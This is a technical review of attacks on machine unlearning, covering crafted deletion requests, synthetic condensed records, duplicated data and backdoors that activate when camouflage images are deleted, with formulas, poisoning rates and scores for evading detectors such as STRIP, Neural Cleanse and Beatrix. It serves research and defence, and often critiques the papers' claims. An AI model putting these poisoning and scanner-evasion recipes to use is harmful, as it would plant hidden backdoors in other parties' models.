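A provider that unlearns whatever file a user uploads assumes that the model trained on that file. Hu and colleagues' attacker exploited this assumption by blending or pushing images she had contributed. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), presented at ICLR in 2025, describes an attacker who requests the deletion of 10 to 100 crafted images that were never in the training set. After the provider unlearns them, the model fails on almost everything else.

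### Differentiating through the deletion

The attacker looks for images that do the most damage when the provider unlearns them. She measures damage as the unlearned model's loss on the data the provider keeps:

g(X) = L_keep(U(θ, X))

X is the forget set and U is the unlearning method, which changes the parameters θ. She raises g by changing the pixels a little at a time, with step size a:

X ← X + a∇g(X)

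The gradient ∇g is awkward to compute because the pixels affect g only through the deletion. Huang, Liu and colleagues mainly attack gradient ascent, and 100 images fit into one batch, so the provider takes a single step, with step size η, to new parameters θ′. Leaving out minor details of the optimiser, the chain rule gives

∇g(X) = η · ∇_X∇_θL(θ; X) · ∇L_keep(θ′)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that most hurts the model's performance on the remaining data. The middle factor converts this direction into pixel changes that turn the deletion step towards it. Standard software can compute the product without storing the full matrix of second derivatives.

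Besides white-box access, the attacker needs some of the remaining training data, or similar data, to measure L_keep. A thousand rounds took about 71 seconds on one data-centre graphics card for CIFAR-10, and 13 to 29 minutes for ImageNet.

A simple linear classifier shows how small changes can add up to a total failure. Suppose that training just adds up the records, each multiplied by its label (1 or −1), and that deletion subtracts them again. If the n records have length 1 and lie almost at right angles to each other, their sum h has length √n. The attacker shifts each of her m records by a distance ε, so that each deletion also subtracts a piece of length ε from h itself. Every remaining record had a score of about 1 for its correct label, and this becomes

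1 − mε/√n

With 10,000 records and ε = 0.5, the score turns negative once the attacker deletes more than 200 records, and the classifier then gets every remaining record wrong. Unlearning is exact in this example when the request is honest, so the shifted records cause the whole failure. Huang, Liu and colleagues warn that the proof does not cover neural networks, where they suspect the failure instead occurs because small changes to the pixels can produce large changes in the gradient.

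### Losses instead of parameters

The black-box attacker can't compute ∇g, so she estimates it. She adds a small random pattern Δ to her images, then subtracts the same pattern from them, and compares the resulting damage:

∇g(X) ≈ [(g(X + Δ) − g(X − Δ)) / 2] · Δ

If adding the pattern does more damage than subtracting it, the attacker moves the images towards the pattern. She can also work on several versions of the forget set at once and keep the most damaging one.

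The experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNeXt-50 on ImageNet. After an honest request, the CIFAR-10 model had 87 to 88 per cent test accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points lower test accuracy was after a crafted request than after an honest one of the same size, averaged over five forget sets.

| Images in request | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | ImageNet, white-box | ImageNet, black-box |
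|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 62.4 |
| 20 | 82.3 | 24.7 | 69.3 | 53.8 |
| 50 | 80.8 | 14.2 | 86.2 | 50.4 |
| 100 | 81.5 | 10.1 | 88.3 | 23.7 |

Huang, Liu and colleagues report final test accuracies as low as 3.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 per cent on ImageNet for the white-box attack. Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the model had become systematically wrong. For the black-box attack they report 8.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 per cent on ImageNet. The 8.5 per cent figure doesn't fit their detailed results, in which the largest black-box fall was 38 points, which would leave the model at about 49 per cent.

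These numbers also favour the attacker, because each is the best result from many combinations of attack settings. The averages hide a lot of variation. With ten ImageNet images, the white-box attack did worse than the black-box one, although it uses strictly more information, and its results varied widely between forget sets.

The attack could also target a single class. On CIFAR-10, it greatly reduced accuracy on the chosen class, while accuracy on the other classes fell by less than 10 points.

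### What a query costs here

The paper doesn't report a total query count, but the algorithm implies one. In its simplest form, each step needs two evaluations of g to estimate the gradient and a third to score the result, or about 3,000 over 1,000 steps. On ImageNet the attacker averages several gradient estimates per step, and with five she needs about 11,000 evaluations. The largest settings in the CIFAR-10 search use three versions of the forget set, five estimates for each and 5,000 steps, which comes to roughly 225,000 evaluations.

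The kind of query matters more than the number of queries. Hu and colleagues' attacker asks the model for ordinary predictions, which any user can do. In this attack, by contrast, the provider would have to answer each query by unlearning a trial forget set, reporting the new model's loss on the remaining training data, and then restoring the old model. No sensible provider would do this 3,000 times for an outsider. The attacker could run the trials on her own copy of the model, but then she has white-box access. Calling this attack "black-box" is therefore misleading about what it demands.

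Attacking through a surrogate model is more plausible. Huang, Liu and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, crafted forget sets against it, and submitted them to someone else's model. Accuracy on the remaining data fell by an average of 48.4 points with 10 images, 29.4 with 20, and 3.6 with 100. The attacker sent no queries to the target model but had the training set.

Two further tests assumed that the attacker knows less. In the first, she had no training images, so she started with pictures from CIFAR-100 or with random pixels. Ten images that started as CIFAR-100 pictures lowered accuracy on the remaining data by 30.7 points, and ten that started as random pixels lowered it by 67.1. But this was the black-box attack, in which every query returns the loss on the provider's own data, so she still got thousands of measurements from the training set.

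In the second test, the attacker prepared the request for a different unlearning method from the one the provider used. The three methods were plain gradient ascent and two versions designed to also preserve the model's behaviour on the remaining data. With white-box access and 20 images, accuracy fell by 91 to 94 points regardless of which method the attacker had expected. Because the methods are closely related, this result provides little evidence about other kinds of unlearning. The attack has no effect on a provider that retrains from scratch, because the training set contains no matching record to leave out.

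A provider that uses gradient ascent could limit how far one request may move the parameters. This might help a lot because all the damage comes from a single step, but Huang, Liu and colleagues report no test of such a limit. Even a quick accuracy test before deployment would reveal a drop from 88 to 4 per cent.

### Checking that the data is real

Matching requests against the training records should stop these attacks, and the strictest form of matching compares cryptographic hashes. Changing one pixel changes the hash, so the provider rejects anything that isn't identical to a training record. This includes requests from honest users who have only JPEG copies, a concern Hu and colleagues raised, because JPEG compression can alter pixels even at the highest quality setting.

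To let such requests through, the provider has to accept uploads that are merely close to a stored record. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested six ways to measure closeness. Four are perceptual hashes, short codes that change only slightly when a picture does. One of them, average hashing, shrinks the picture and records which parts are brighter than the average. The fifth measure, LPIPS, compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. The sixth compares pixels directly, so the provider has to keep every training image.

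The experiment compared 100 crafted CIFAR-10 images with honest requests, which were JPEG copies of the originals saved at various quality levels. Each measure's AUROC is the chance that a random crafted image lies further from its original than a random honest copy does. A perfect check scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

When the attacker could change the pixels freely, most measures scored above 0.7. When she kept the total change small, most scored well below 0.5, so the crafted images looked more genuine than the honest copies. LPIPS went from one of the best measures to the worst. Moving the threshold doesn't solve this, because one loose enough to accept most honest copies will usually admit even more of the crafted images. Keeping the change small weakened the attack only slightly.

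Similarity search is a better idea. The provider uses the upload only to find the closest image in its training set, then unlearns the stored image. The crafted pixels never reach the model, and a user with a JPEG copy can still get her photograph removed. Asking users for a record number instead of a file would have the same effect. But the provider must then keep the whole training set, which Hu and colleagues' cloud company deliberately did not do. The provider must also check ownership separately, because anyone with a copy of a stranger's photograph could use it to delete the original.

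The attacker can still choose which genuine records to delete. Huang, Liu and colleagues drew 3,000 random forget sets of ten CIFAR-10 images and unlearned each by gradient ascent. The worst set raised the error on the remaining data to 30.9 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for a normal one. An attacker would need the right to delete those ten images and a way to find out that they were the harmful ones. If a service handles thousands of small requests this way, honest users might also submit a harmful combination by accident. With exact retraining, the choice of records mattered much less, though slightly more for large forget sets than for small ones.

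### Records made to be deleted

In 2024 Ma and colleagues proposed an attack that gets past even exact hash checks. As in the slow-down attack, the attacker asks the provider to delete exactly the records she submitted for training. The model did train on these records, but the attacker made them artificially.

She uses dataset condensation, which packs the information in many images into a few synthetic ones. She starts with a set of real images x_i from one class and adjusts the synthetic images m_j to minimise

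E_φ ‖mean of φ(x_i) − mean of φ(m_j)‖²

φ is a neural network that turns an image into a list of features, and E_φ averages over many networks with different random parameters. When the two means agree, a few synthetic images can represent the whole class. They keep the correct label and do not lower the model's accuracy. But unlearning them with an approximate method also makes the model worse on the real images they resemble.

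Ma and colleagues tested three levels of knowledge about the other users' data. An attacker who colludes with the model's developer has all of it. One who colludes with a few other users has 1 to 10 per cent of it. An attacker working alone has none and uses a public dataset instead. The table compares test accuracy after deleting ordinary images with accuracy after deleting the same share of synthetic ones.

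| Other data known | Dataset | Gradient ascent, ordinary / synthetic | Second-order method, ordinary / synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | CIFAR-10 | 89.4% / 69.8% | 89.6% / 57.5% |
| 10% | CIFAR-10 | 88.7% / 70.8% | 89.5% / 64.3% |
| 2% | CIFAR-10 | 89.3% / 77.8% | 90.0% / 77.6% |
| None | MNIST-M | 98.5% / 74.9% | 98.2% / 69.3% |
| None | Tiny ImageNet, some classes | 74.3% / 68.3% | 74.0% / 63.3% |

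The CIFAR-10 attacks used only 100 images, or 0.2 per cent of the training set. Amnesiac Unlearning was the most vulnerable method. With it, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell to about 10 per cent even when the attacker knew 2 per cent of the data.

The results for an attacker with no access to the training data are harder to judge. For MNIST-M, which consists of MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds, she built her 200 images from MNIST, a substitute about as close as possible. For Tiny ImageNet, she used CIFAR-10 images from classes the two datasets share, such as cats and cars. This is a fairer test, and the extra damage from gradient ascent shrank to 6 points. It was 22 points with Amnesiac Unlearning, where deleting ordinary images already did considerable harm.

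The damage seems to come from an unlearning update that goes too far. Ma and colleagues attribute it to the model losing the information in the synthetic images, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the real images with the same information are still in the training set. A model that never saw the synthetic images reached 89.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, as good as the one that did. Exact retraining would therefore remove the synthetic images' contribution without harm, and Ma and colleagues' own comparison of attacks lists only approximate unlearning as vulnerable.

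The attacker otherwise needs only for the provider to accept 100 to 200 synthetic images for training. She needs no access to the model, no queries and no knowledge of which approximate unlearning method the provider uses. Automatic screening may not stop her. Five detectors that caught 57 to 100 per cent of ordinary backdoor samples on CIFAR-10 caught none of hers, because they look for records that differ from the rest of their class and her images are near its centre. The tests did not measure whether a person looking through the data would notice her images.

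Ma and colleagues suggest that providers monitor the deletion itself. Their synthetic images are harder to unlearn than ordinary ones, so a provider could hold any request that requires unusually large changes to the model and have someone review it. Like Hu and colleagues, they also recommend testing the model's accuracy after each deletion, which would easily reveal a 12-point drop.

### Deleting a copy and keeping the original

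Record matching assumes that a record appears in the training set only once. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, USENIX Security, August 2025) studies what happens when it appears twice. The attacker copies another user's records, gets the copies into the training set, and later asks the provider to delete them, while the originals stay in the set.

The attacker mainly wants to make the provider look dishonest. After the deletion, she tests the model on her records, finds that it still classifies them with suspiciously high accuracy, and accuses the provider of ignoring her request. In the main experiments, the provider deleted 600 images and retrained from scratch. With a small network on CIFAR-10, the retrained model classified 72.2 per cent of the deleted images correctly, compared with 67.8 per cent of the test images. With a ResNet on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs,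 the figures were 100 and 94.4 per cent. Deleting 2,000 images gave similar results.

Retraining did what the definition of unlearning requires, though Ye and colleagues describe the result as a failure of retraining. The attacker's test failed because it can't tell her copies from the originals. That may not reassure a provider facing a public accusation, but the provider could answer by showing that the other records exist.

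In a second test, the researchers put the same trigger on the attacker's copies and the other user's originals. The retrained CIFAR-10 model still responded to the trigger 99.96 per cent of the time. This apparently more damning result requires an attacker who controls both sets, because someone who merely copies a stranger's photographs can't add a trigger to the originals.

Providers can search for duplicates, and exact copies are easy to find. The attacker therefore trains an autoencoder, a network that takes in an image and outputs a new version of it, to minimise

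‖E(x_copy) − E(x_original)‖ − λ‖x_copy − x_original‖

E extracts features using a public image classifier, and λ balances the two terms. The first term keeps the copy similar in the features that a classifier relies on, while the second makes its pixels as different as possible. A detector that compared features from another public classifier found about half of these near-copies.

It is also unclear what the provider should do with the duplicates it finds. In the main experiments, it refused to delete them. That protects the model, but it would also turn away an honest person whose photograph someone else had copied. An attacker could block a victim's deletion request by planting duplicates of the victim's data. Ye and colleagues also tried deleting both versions. After retraining, accuracy on the deleted images was still 7 points above test accuracy when the detector found half the duplicates,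 but the gap was under 2 points when they assumed a perfect detector. Under this policy, though, an attacker could use copies to get other people's records deleted.

Some approximate methods also reduced the model's accuracy. One method, which trains briefly on the forget set with random wrong labels, cut test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 69 to 12 per cent. Further training on the remaining data brought accuracy back to about 66 per cent. The main experiments did not delete unduplicated records for comparison, so duplication may not have caused the drop.

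The attack is more destructive in federated learning. The attacker returns a copy of the shared model in every round instead of a genuine update, and later asks the server to unlearn her contributions. Gradient ascent then erases much of what the model had learned from all participants. Test accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.2 to 18.5 per cent with exact copies. With near-copies, it fell to 43.1 per cent even though the server was screening for duplicates. Retraining without her contributions kept accuracy at 97.8 per cent. Ye and colleagues found a milder effect in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Unlearning a copied training environment lowered the agent's average reward in the original environment from 53.6 to about 42.

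For the basic attack, the attacker needs the victim's records, a way to plant an equal number of her own, and a public classifier for making near-copies. She doesn't need the model's parameters or the unlearning method. She needs to query the model only for the accusation, to show how it treats her deleted records.

### Choosing the target last

An attacker who poisons training data usually has to decide before training what the poison should do. *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that lets her postpone the decision until she requests the deletion. She plants several groups of records, and deleting records from a group pushes the model's parameters in a particular direction. By combining deletions from different groups, she can steer the model towards whichever mistake she wants.

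With two parameters, three pushes at angles of 120 degrees are enough, because any direction in the plane is a mixture of two of them. With three parameters, the attacker needs four, pointing to the corners of a tetrahedron. The general shape is a regular simplex, and Zhou and colleagues choose the groups so that their pushes form one that is as large and even as possible.

If the parameters are now θ and the attacker wants θ_target, she picks deletions whose combined push is close to θ_target − θ. This works only if the pushes are predictable, and the loss surface of a neural network is full of bumps and hollows. She therefore centres her groups on records x for which the surface is nearly bowl-shaped. To find them, she compares the loss L_x with L′_x, the closest bowl-shaped surface that lies below it, and minimises the largest gap:

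max over θ of |L_x(θ) − L′_x(θ)|

In one experiment the provider unlearned 5 per cent of CIFAR-100, or 2,500 images, from a VGG-16 network. The attack's success rate rose from zero before the deletion to 88–92 per cent with four approximate unlearning methods and about 90 per cent with SISA, so sharding and retraining did not prevent the attack. Test accuracy fell from about 48 to 44 per cent, a small enough change for a provider to miss.

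The new attack was only 1 to 3 points better than the best of nine earlier attacks when the target was fixed in advance. The gap was larger when the attacker had to leave the choice of target until later. Zhou and colleagues made the other attacks divide their poison among 5, 10 or 20 possible targets, and the success rate of the weakest fell to 5.9 per cent, while the new attack reached 88.3 per cent. The attacker could also use one planted dataset for several attacks in a row, as long as she had records left to delete.

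Zhou and colleagues believe theirs is the first attack that lets the attacker choose a target during unlearning. That is debatable, since Zhao and colleagues' attacker could already pick a target after training and then search her genuine records for a harmful forget set. Zhou and colleagues also claim that their attack can reach arbitrary targets, but a simplex with n corners covers only n − 1 dimensions, while a VGG-16 has more than ten million parameters. The attacker therefore can't steer the model to every set of parameter values, although the experiments suggest she doesn't need to.

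For this flexibility, the attacker must know the architecture, the loss function and the training process, and must have the model's parameters from a checkpoint when she makes her request. She must also have planted 5 to 20 per cent of the training set, though she does not need the other users' data. Ma and colleagues' attacker plants well under 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 and never sees the model, but she can only make the model worse.

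## Backdoors built without access to the model (2025–2026)

*ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) describes an attacker who hides a backdoor in the provider's model without ever seeing the model, then activates it with a deletion request. She doesn't train a surrogate model and needs no data beyond her own, but she has to plant thousands of records, some of them with wrong labels.

### The trigger, some noise and the true label

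The attacker is an ordinary contributor to a crowd-sourced dataset. She starts with any known trigger Δ. Her poison samples are images with the trigger and the wrong label y_t. Her camouflage samples also carry the trigger, but she adds random noise and keeps the true label:

m = (x + Δ) + η

Here x is the original image and η is the noise, a separate random number for each colour value with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The main experiments used σ = 0.001 and five camouflage samples per poison sample.

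The camouflage works because it gives the model conflicting information. With the poison alone, the model learns to associate the trigger with the label y_t, and heat maps of the image regions that influence its decision concentrate on the trigger. When Alam and colleagues added noisy, correctly labelled copies, the heat maps spread over the rest of the image. The copies weaken the link between trigger and label but don't erase it, because the poison stays in the training set, and once the camouflage is removed, nothing counteracts the poison. Alam and colleagues argue that the noise must be moderate, since very faint noise hardly influences the model and strong noise makes it fit irrelevant details.

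Their measurements suggest that the true labels are mainly what keeps the backdoor hidden before deletion, and that the noise adds little. With the simplest trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate before deletion was 17.7 per cent at σ = 0.001 and only 20.6 per cent with a hundredth of that noise. It rose clearly only at σ = 0.1, to 33.6 per cent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, σ = 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, and saving the image in an ordinary file format would round most of the noise away. In that case the camouflage is little more than a triggered image with the correct label, much like the grey squares that Zhang and colleagues used in 2023.

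The success rates on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. With five camouflage samples per poison sample, one triggered training image in six, or 16.7 per cent, has the wrong label, and the four triggers tested succeeded 17.3 to 18.7 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of each, half the triggered images have the wrong label, and success was 52 to 63 per cent. The model seems to roughly reproduce the mix of labels it saw. On the other datasets, success was usually lower than this rule would predict.

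### How many records it takes

Alam and colleagues tested four existing triggers. BadNets adds a small checkerboard to the corner of the image, FTrojan changes the image's frequencies, BppAttack reduces the number of colour shades, and WaNet slightly warps the image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 clean images, so a poisoning rate of 1 per cent means 500 poison samples, and using five camouflage samples for each adds another 2,500.

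| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Poison samples | Camouflage samples | Success without camouflage | Success with camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 500 | 2,500 | 100% | 17.7% |
| FTrojan | 2% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 99.9% | 17.9% |
| BppAttack | 3% | 1,500 | 7,500 | 98.7% | 17.3% |
| WaNet | 10% | 5,000 | 25,000 | 97.7% | 18.7% |

The attacker supplies 3,000 of 53,000 training images (5.7 per cent) for BadNets and 30,000 of 80,000 (37.5 per cent) for WaNet. At 20 pictures a day, uploading them would take five months for BadNets and more than four years for WaNet. The deletion requests for WaNet would cover almost a third of the training set, and any provider would surely notice them.

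Alam and colleagues deleted the records with what they call the naive version of SISA, presumably plain retraining without those records. The next table shows the success rates averaged over the four triggers.

| Dataset | Without camouflage | With camouflage | After deleting the camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 17.9% | 99.3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.6% | 6.6% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.7% | 9.2% | 93.8% |
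| Tiny ImageNet | 96.0% | 11.6% | 95.2% |

The recipe stayed the same across datasets, although each used a different architecture. After the deletion, accuracy on ordinary images was only about 1.4 points lower than in a model trained with poison alone, although the drop was about 3.5 points for WaNet.

The attack succeeds much less often if the provider grants only some of the deletion requests. If it deletes 2,000 of the 2,500 BadNets camouflage samples and retrains, 500 camouflage samples and 500 poison samples remain. A model trained on that mixture responded to the trigger 63.4 per cent of the time. For WaNet, 20,000 deletions would bring the success rate to about 53 per cent.

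Zhang and colleagues' attack already worked without auxiliary data, but Alam and colleagues omit it from their comparison and present this feature of ReVeil as new. Zhang and colleagues' attacker planted only 400 images on CIFAR-10 and had a success rate of 78 per cent after deletion. Huang, Mao and Zhong's attacker planted 800 and reached 100 per cent, but needed a surrogate model and extra data. ReVeil's attacker plants 3,000 images instead of doing that preparation. Skipping the preparation doesn't always take more images, though, since Zhang and colleagues' attacker planted fewer with no more access than ReVeil's. The attacks also used different architectures and triggers, so their image counts aren't directly comparable.

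ReVeil may also work less well if the provider uses approximate unlearning instead of retraining. Alam and colleagues expect it to work there because approximate methods are designed to produce a model close to the retrained one, but they did not test this. When Huang, Mao and Zhong reran Zhang and colleagues' similar camouflage against two approximate methods, the attack succeeded only 50 to 53 per cent of the time after deletion.

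### Getting past the scanners

The attacker needs so much camouflage partly because the provider checks the model before release. Alam and colleagues tested three detectors, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Beatrix. STRIP blends a suspicious input with clean images and flags it if the model keeps giving the same answer, since a strong trigger would dominate every blend. Beatrix looks for abnormal correlations between the network's internal features.

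STRIP, Neural Cleanse and Beatrix all detected BadNets on CIFAR-10 when there was one camouflage sample per poison sample. STRIP's score was 0.024, where any positive score signals a backdoor. Neural Cleanse gave 2.12 against a threshold of 2, and Beatrix gave 31.76 against a threshold of about 7.4. Three camouflage samples per poison sample were enough to evade STRIP (−0.017) and Neural Cleanse (1.77). Evading Beatrix took four, which brought its score just below the threshold, to 7.01. An attacker who expected the provider to run only Neural Cleanse could plant 1,000 fewer images than in the main experiment.

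These tests were run on the model while the camouflage was still in place. Alam and colleagues report no scan after the deletion, when a BadNets trigger that works almost every time should be much easier to find. Scanners did find Huang, Mao and Zhong's visible patch after deletion. Alam and colleagues also suggest that a provider could inspect the deletion requests, but they did not try this.

### The Clearview AI example

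Alam and colleagues illustrate why access matters with Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition to the police. They argue that the company can't let the public query its models without endangering public safety, which would rule out attacks that need queries. But it trains on photographs from the public web, so an attacker could post crafted pictures and wait for the company to collect them.

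The attacker still has two problems. She has to get wrong labels into the training data, which is difficult if the company assigns the labels itself. She also needs a deletion that changes the model. Consumer Watchdog, a US advocacy group that has called for regulators to investigate Clearview AI, quotes the company's deletion form, on which people submit a picture so that the company can find "search results that pertain to you". Clearview AI could remove someone's photographs from its search results without retraining any model, and the camouflage would then keep suppressing the backdoor. The form also covers one person at a time, whereas ReVeil's camouflage comes from many classes, which in a face-recognition model could mean many people.

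### Deleting the clean versions

Arazzi and colleagues designed an attack in which the attacker plants correctly labelled poison that creates a deliberately weak backdoor. She later requests the deletion of the clean versions of the poisoned images, which strengthens the backdoor. A provider that screens deletion requests for strange images would find nothing, because those images are unaltered. The attacker needs no camouflage, and has to get altered images past a filter only once, before training.

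The attack may work because a poisoned picture gives the model two clues to its label, the object and the trigger. Unlearning the clean version of the picture weakens the first clue, so the model relies more on the trigger. The attacker needs more data than ReVeil's attacker, because Arazzi and colleagues assume she has the model's clean training data.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* that the forget set isn't limited to records the attacker supplied for training. If a clean picture is in the training set as someone else's record, the attacker has no right to delete it. If she replaced it with her poisoned version before training, record matching finds nothing to delete. She could avoid both problems by also submitting the clean picture, but she would have to plant more records.

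To test how much the objection matters, they reran the attack both in its original form and in a version that deletes only records the model trained on. With first-order unlearning on CIFAR-10, success rose from 22.8 to 41.7 per cent in the original version and from 21.3 to 39.5 per cent in the restricted one. With SISA, it rose from 14.3 to 83.5 per cent in the original and from 15.8 to 76.7 per cent in the restricted version. On ImageNet-10, ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, the restricted version ended with slightly higher success than the original under two of three unlearning methods. So although the original attack breaks the rule, its success doesn't depend much on doing so. The original version's SISA result is odd, because retraining can't remove a picture that was never in the training set, and the paper doesn't explain what SISA deleted.

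*BadFU* already requires every deleted record to have taken part in training, and it makes camouflage without calculating anything from the poison. But in federated learning, the server sends each participant the current model in every round, so the attacker has white-box access even if her method makes little use of it. She may also start with a large share of the data. In a network of a few hospitals, for example, one specialist clinic could hold most of the examples of a disease.

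### Two generators and correct labels

Zhao, Li and colleagues sought a backdoor that needs no access to the provider's model, in which every planted image keeps its correct label and the attacker deletes only images she supplied. They write that earlier attacks do not fully meet the last two conditions, although Huang, Mao and Zhong had already combined correctly labelled poison with camouflage supplied by the attacker. The newer attack differs mainly in designing the poison and the camouflage together.

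The attack uses two generators, neural networks that take in an image and output a small change to it. The trigger generator produces a different faint trigger for every image. A filter keeps only gradual variations across the picture, and a slight blur smooths the result, so there is no obvious patch. The attacker makes the poisoned images by adding these triggers to images of the target class, in this case aeroplanes. Because the triggers appear only on correctly labelled aeroplanes, the model learns to associate them with that class.

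The second generator makes the camouflage. It takes images of other classes, such as cats and trucks, that already carry the trigger, and changes them again so that training on them suppresses the backdoor.

The trigger generator learns by minimising the average over the attacker's images of

L(B(x), y; θ) + 2·L(B(x), y_t; θ′) + 0.8·L(B(x), y; θ_clean) + 0.02·‖B(x) − x‖²

B(x) is the image with its trigger and L is the loss. θ and θ′ are the parameters of a surrogate model before and after unlearning, and θ_clean are those of a model trained only on clean data. The first term keeps the backdoor inactive before the deletion, and the second makes it work afterwards. The last term keeps the change small.

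The third term requires an untampered model to classify triggered images correctly. Without it, the generator might find a pattern that makes any model misclassify images, which would not be a backdoor. Liu, Wang and colleagues' attack without poison did not rule this out.

For the camouflage generator, the main quantity to minimise is

1 + (g_c · g_b) / (‖g_c‖ ‖g_b‖)

where g_c is the gradient of the loss on a camouflage sample with its true label, and g_b is the gradient on the same triggered picture, before the camouflage change, with the label "aeroplane". The expression is 0 when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so that training on the camouflage cancels the trigger's pull. Di and colleagues used gradient matching in a similar way to hide a single misclassified image. A second term uses a reference model trained with the poison but no camouflage, and pushes that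 model's score for the true label at least 5 points above its score for "aeroplane". Two further terms keep the camouflage correctly classified and the changes small.

Training the generators is a bilevel problem, in which the score of one optimisation depends on the result of another. In each round, the attacker uses the current generators to make poison and camouflage, trains the surrogate on the mixture, and unlearns some of the camouflage. She then updates both generators based on how the surrogate behaves. Tracing how each pixel influenced the whole training run would take too much computation, so she treats the trained models as fixed during the update. Zhao, Li and colleagues don't report how long the process takes.

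Two of them had also worked on Song and colleagues' reverse attack, which trains a trigger generator in the same way but to create a backdoor that deletion removes. That attack poisoned 5 per cent of the data, or 2,500 images, which is half the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10's training set. Deleting 250 of them with first-order unlearning cut the attack's success rate from 98.4 to 25.1 per cent. With unrolling SGD, the success rate fell from 97.3 to 0.1 per cent, but general accuracy also fell from 94.2 to 83.3 per cent, which is likely to attract attention.

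### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10

In the 2026 attack, poison made up 1 per cent of the training set and camouflage 3 per cent, or 500 and 1,500 images on CIFAR-10. The attacker had 250 camouflage samples deleted on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet-10. The results are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Unlearning method | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
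| CIFAR-10 | SISA, two shards | 8.9% | 89.0% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PUMA | 13.7% | 87.0% | 93.4% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | First-order | 12.7% | 87.9% | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| ImageNet-10 | SISA, two shards | 10.7% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| ImageNet-10 | PUMA | 13.8% | 80.7% | 83.6% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-10 | First-order | 14.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 76.5% |

The attacker plants a third fewer images than with ReVeil's BadNets version and deletes a tenth as many. With the two approximate unlearning methods, though, accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points, enough for a simple test to detect. Much of the drop comes from the unlearning method itself, since unlearning 250 random images from a clean CIFAR-10 model also lowered accuracy by about 7 points.

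The new attack's advantage over Huang, Mao and Zhong's depends on how the provider unlearns. When the older attack was rerun on CIFAR-10 with correctly labelled poison, its success rate after SISA was 89.3 per cent, as good as the new attack's, although it was less well hidden before unlearning, with a success rate of 14.7 per cent. After first-order unlearning, the older attack succeeded only 54.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.9 per cent for the new one.

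Zhao, Li and colleagues also tested whether deleting the camouflage caused the change, using CIFAR-10 and first-order unlearning (here, gradient ascent on the forget set).

| Training data | What the provider unlearned | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Random clean images | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| Clean and poison | Random clean images | 60.7% | 83.6% |
| Clean, poison and camouflage | Clean originals of the camouflage | 12.7% | 36.8% |
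| Clean, poison and camouflage | Camouflage samples | 12.7% | 87.9% |

The clean model hardly responded to the trigger, so this is a real backdoor. Unlearning the camouflage also strengthened it far more than unlearning the same pictures without their alterations. But the second row shows that the update strengthened the backdoor even when it removed random clean images. A model trained with the poison and no camouflage responded to the trigger only 60.7 per cent of the time, so gradient ascent made the attack much stronger than retraining without any camouflage should. A provider that uses this method to save computation may therefore end up with a stronger backdoor than one that retrains.

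The SISA result is harder to explain. Exact deletion of 250 camouflage samples leaves 1,250, and the shards should behave as if the deleted ones had never existed. In a separate test, a model trained with the same amount of poison and only 1,000 camouflage samples had an attack success rate of 21.8 per cent before any deletion. One would expect a lower rate after SISA, but the paper reports 89 per cent. Sharding, or images tuned for SISA, might explain some of the gap, which the paper doesn't discuss. The figure needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

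### Why the surrogate came back

ReVeil's attacker does not need a surrogate model because wrong labels create a strong backdoor on their own, and true labels on triggered images suppress it. An attacker who must keep every label correct has to tune the images instead, which requires a model to test them on. Zhao, Li and colleagues tried a simpler camouflage with Sleeper Agent, an existing clean-label backdoor. They added its trigger and random noise to correctly labelled images, which is close to ReVeil's method. The backdoor already worked 36 to 43 per cent of the time before deletion. In their own attack, removing the gradient and score terms from the camouflage generator raised the success rate before deletion from 12.7 to 25.5 per cent and lowered the rate after deletion from 87.9 to 63.8 per cent.

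The attack still worked when the surrogate and the provider's model had different architectures (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2), and in most cases when the attacker prepared for the wrong unlearning method. Zhao, Li and colleagues say that she uses auxiliary data she can obtain, but they don't say how much she needs, and their published algorithm takes the training set as its input. They report no test with images from another source, so the attack could be considerably weaker for someone who has to collect her own.

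## Attacks on unlearning in language models (2025–2026)

Most of the attacks so far target image classifiers, where a deletion request covers particular pictures. Language models are trained on enormous collections of text, and someone who wants to be forgotten usually can't point to every sentence about them, so they give their name instead. Most research still deals with requests to forget specific passages, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), but a growing share aims to remove everything a model has learned about an entity, such as a person, a company or a book.

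The provider then has to find or write the text to unlearn. *Opt-Out* (2024) points out that developers often conceal their training text, and that isolating everything about one entity would be extremely hard even with full access, so it uses Wikipedia articles. The provider can also use the model's own answers. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), the model writes questions about the entity and answers them, and these pairs become the forget set. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) extracts up to 100 distinctive names, titles and other details from the model's answers and builds artificial text from them.

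With this text, the provider updates the model approximately, typically by minimising

forget loss + γ · retain loss

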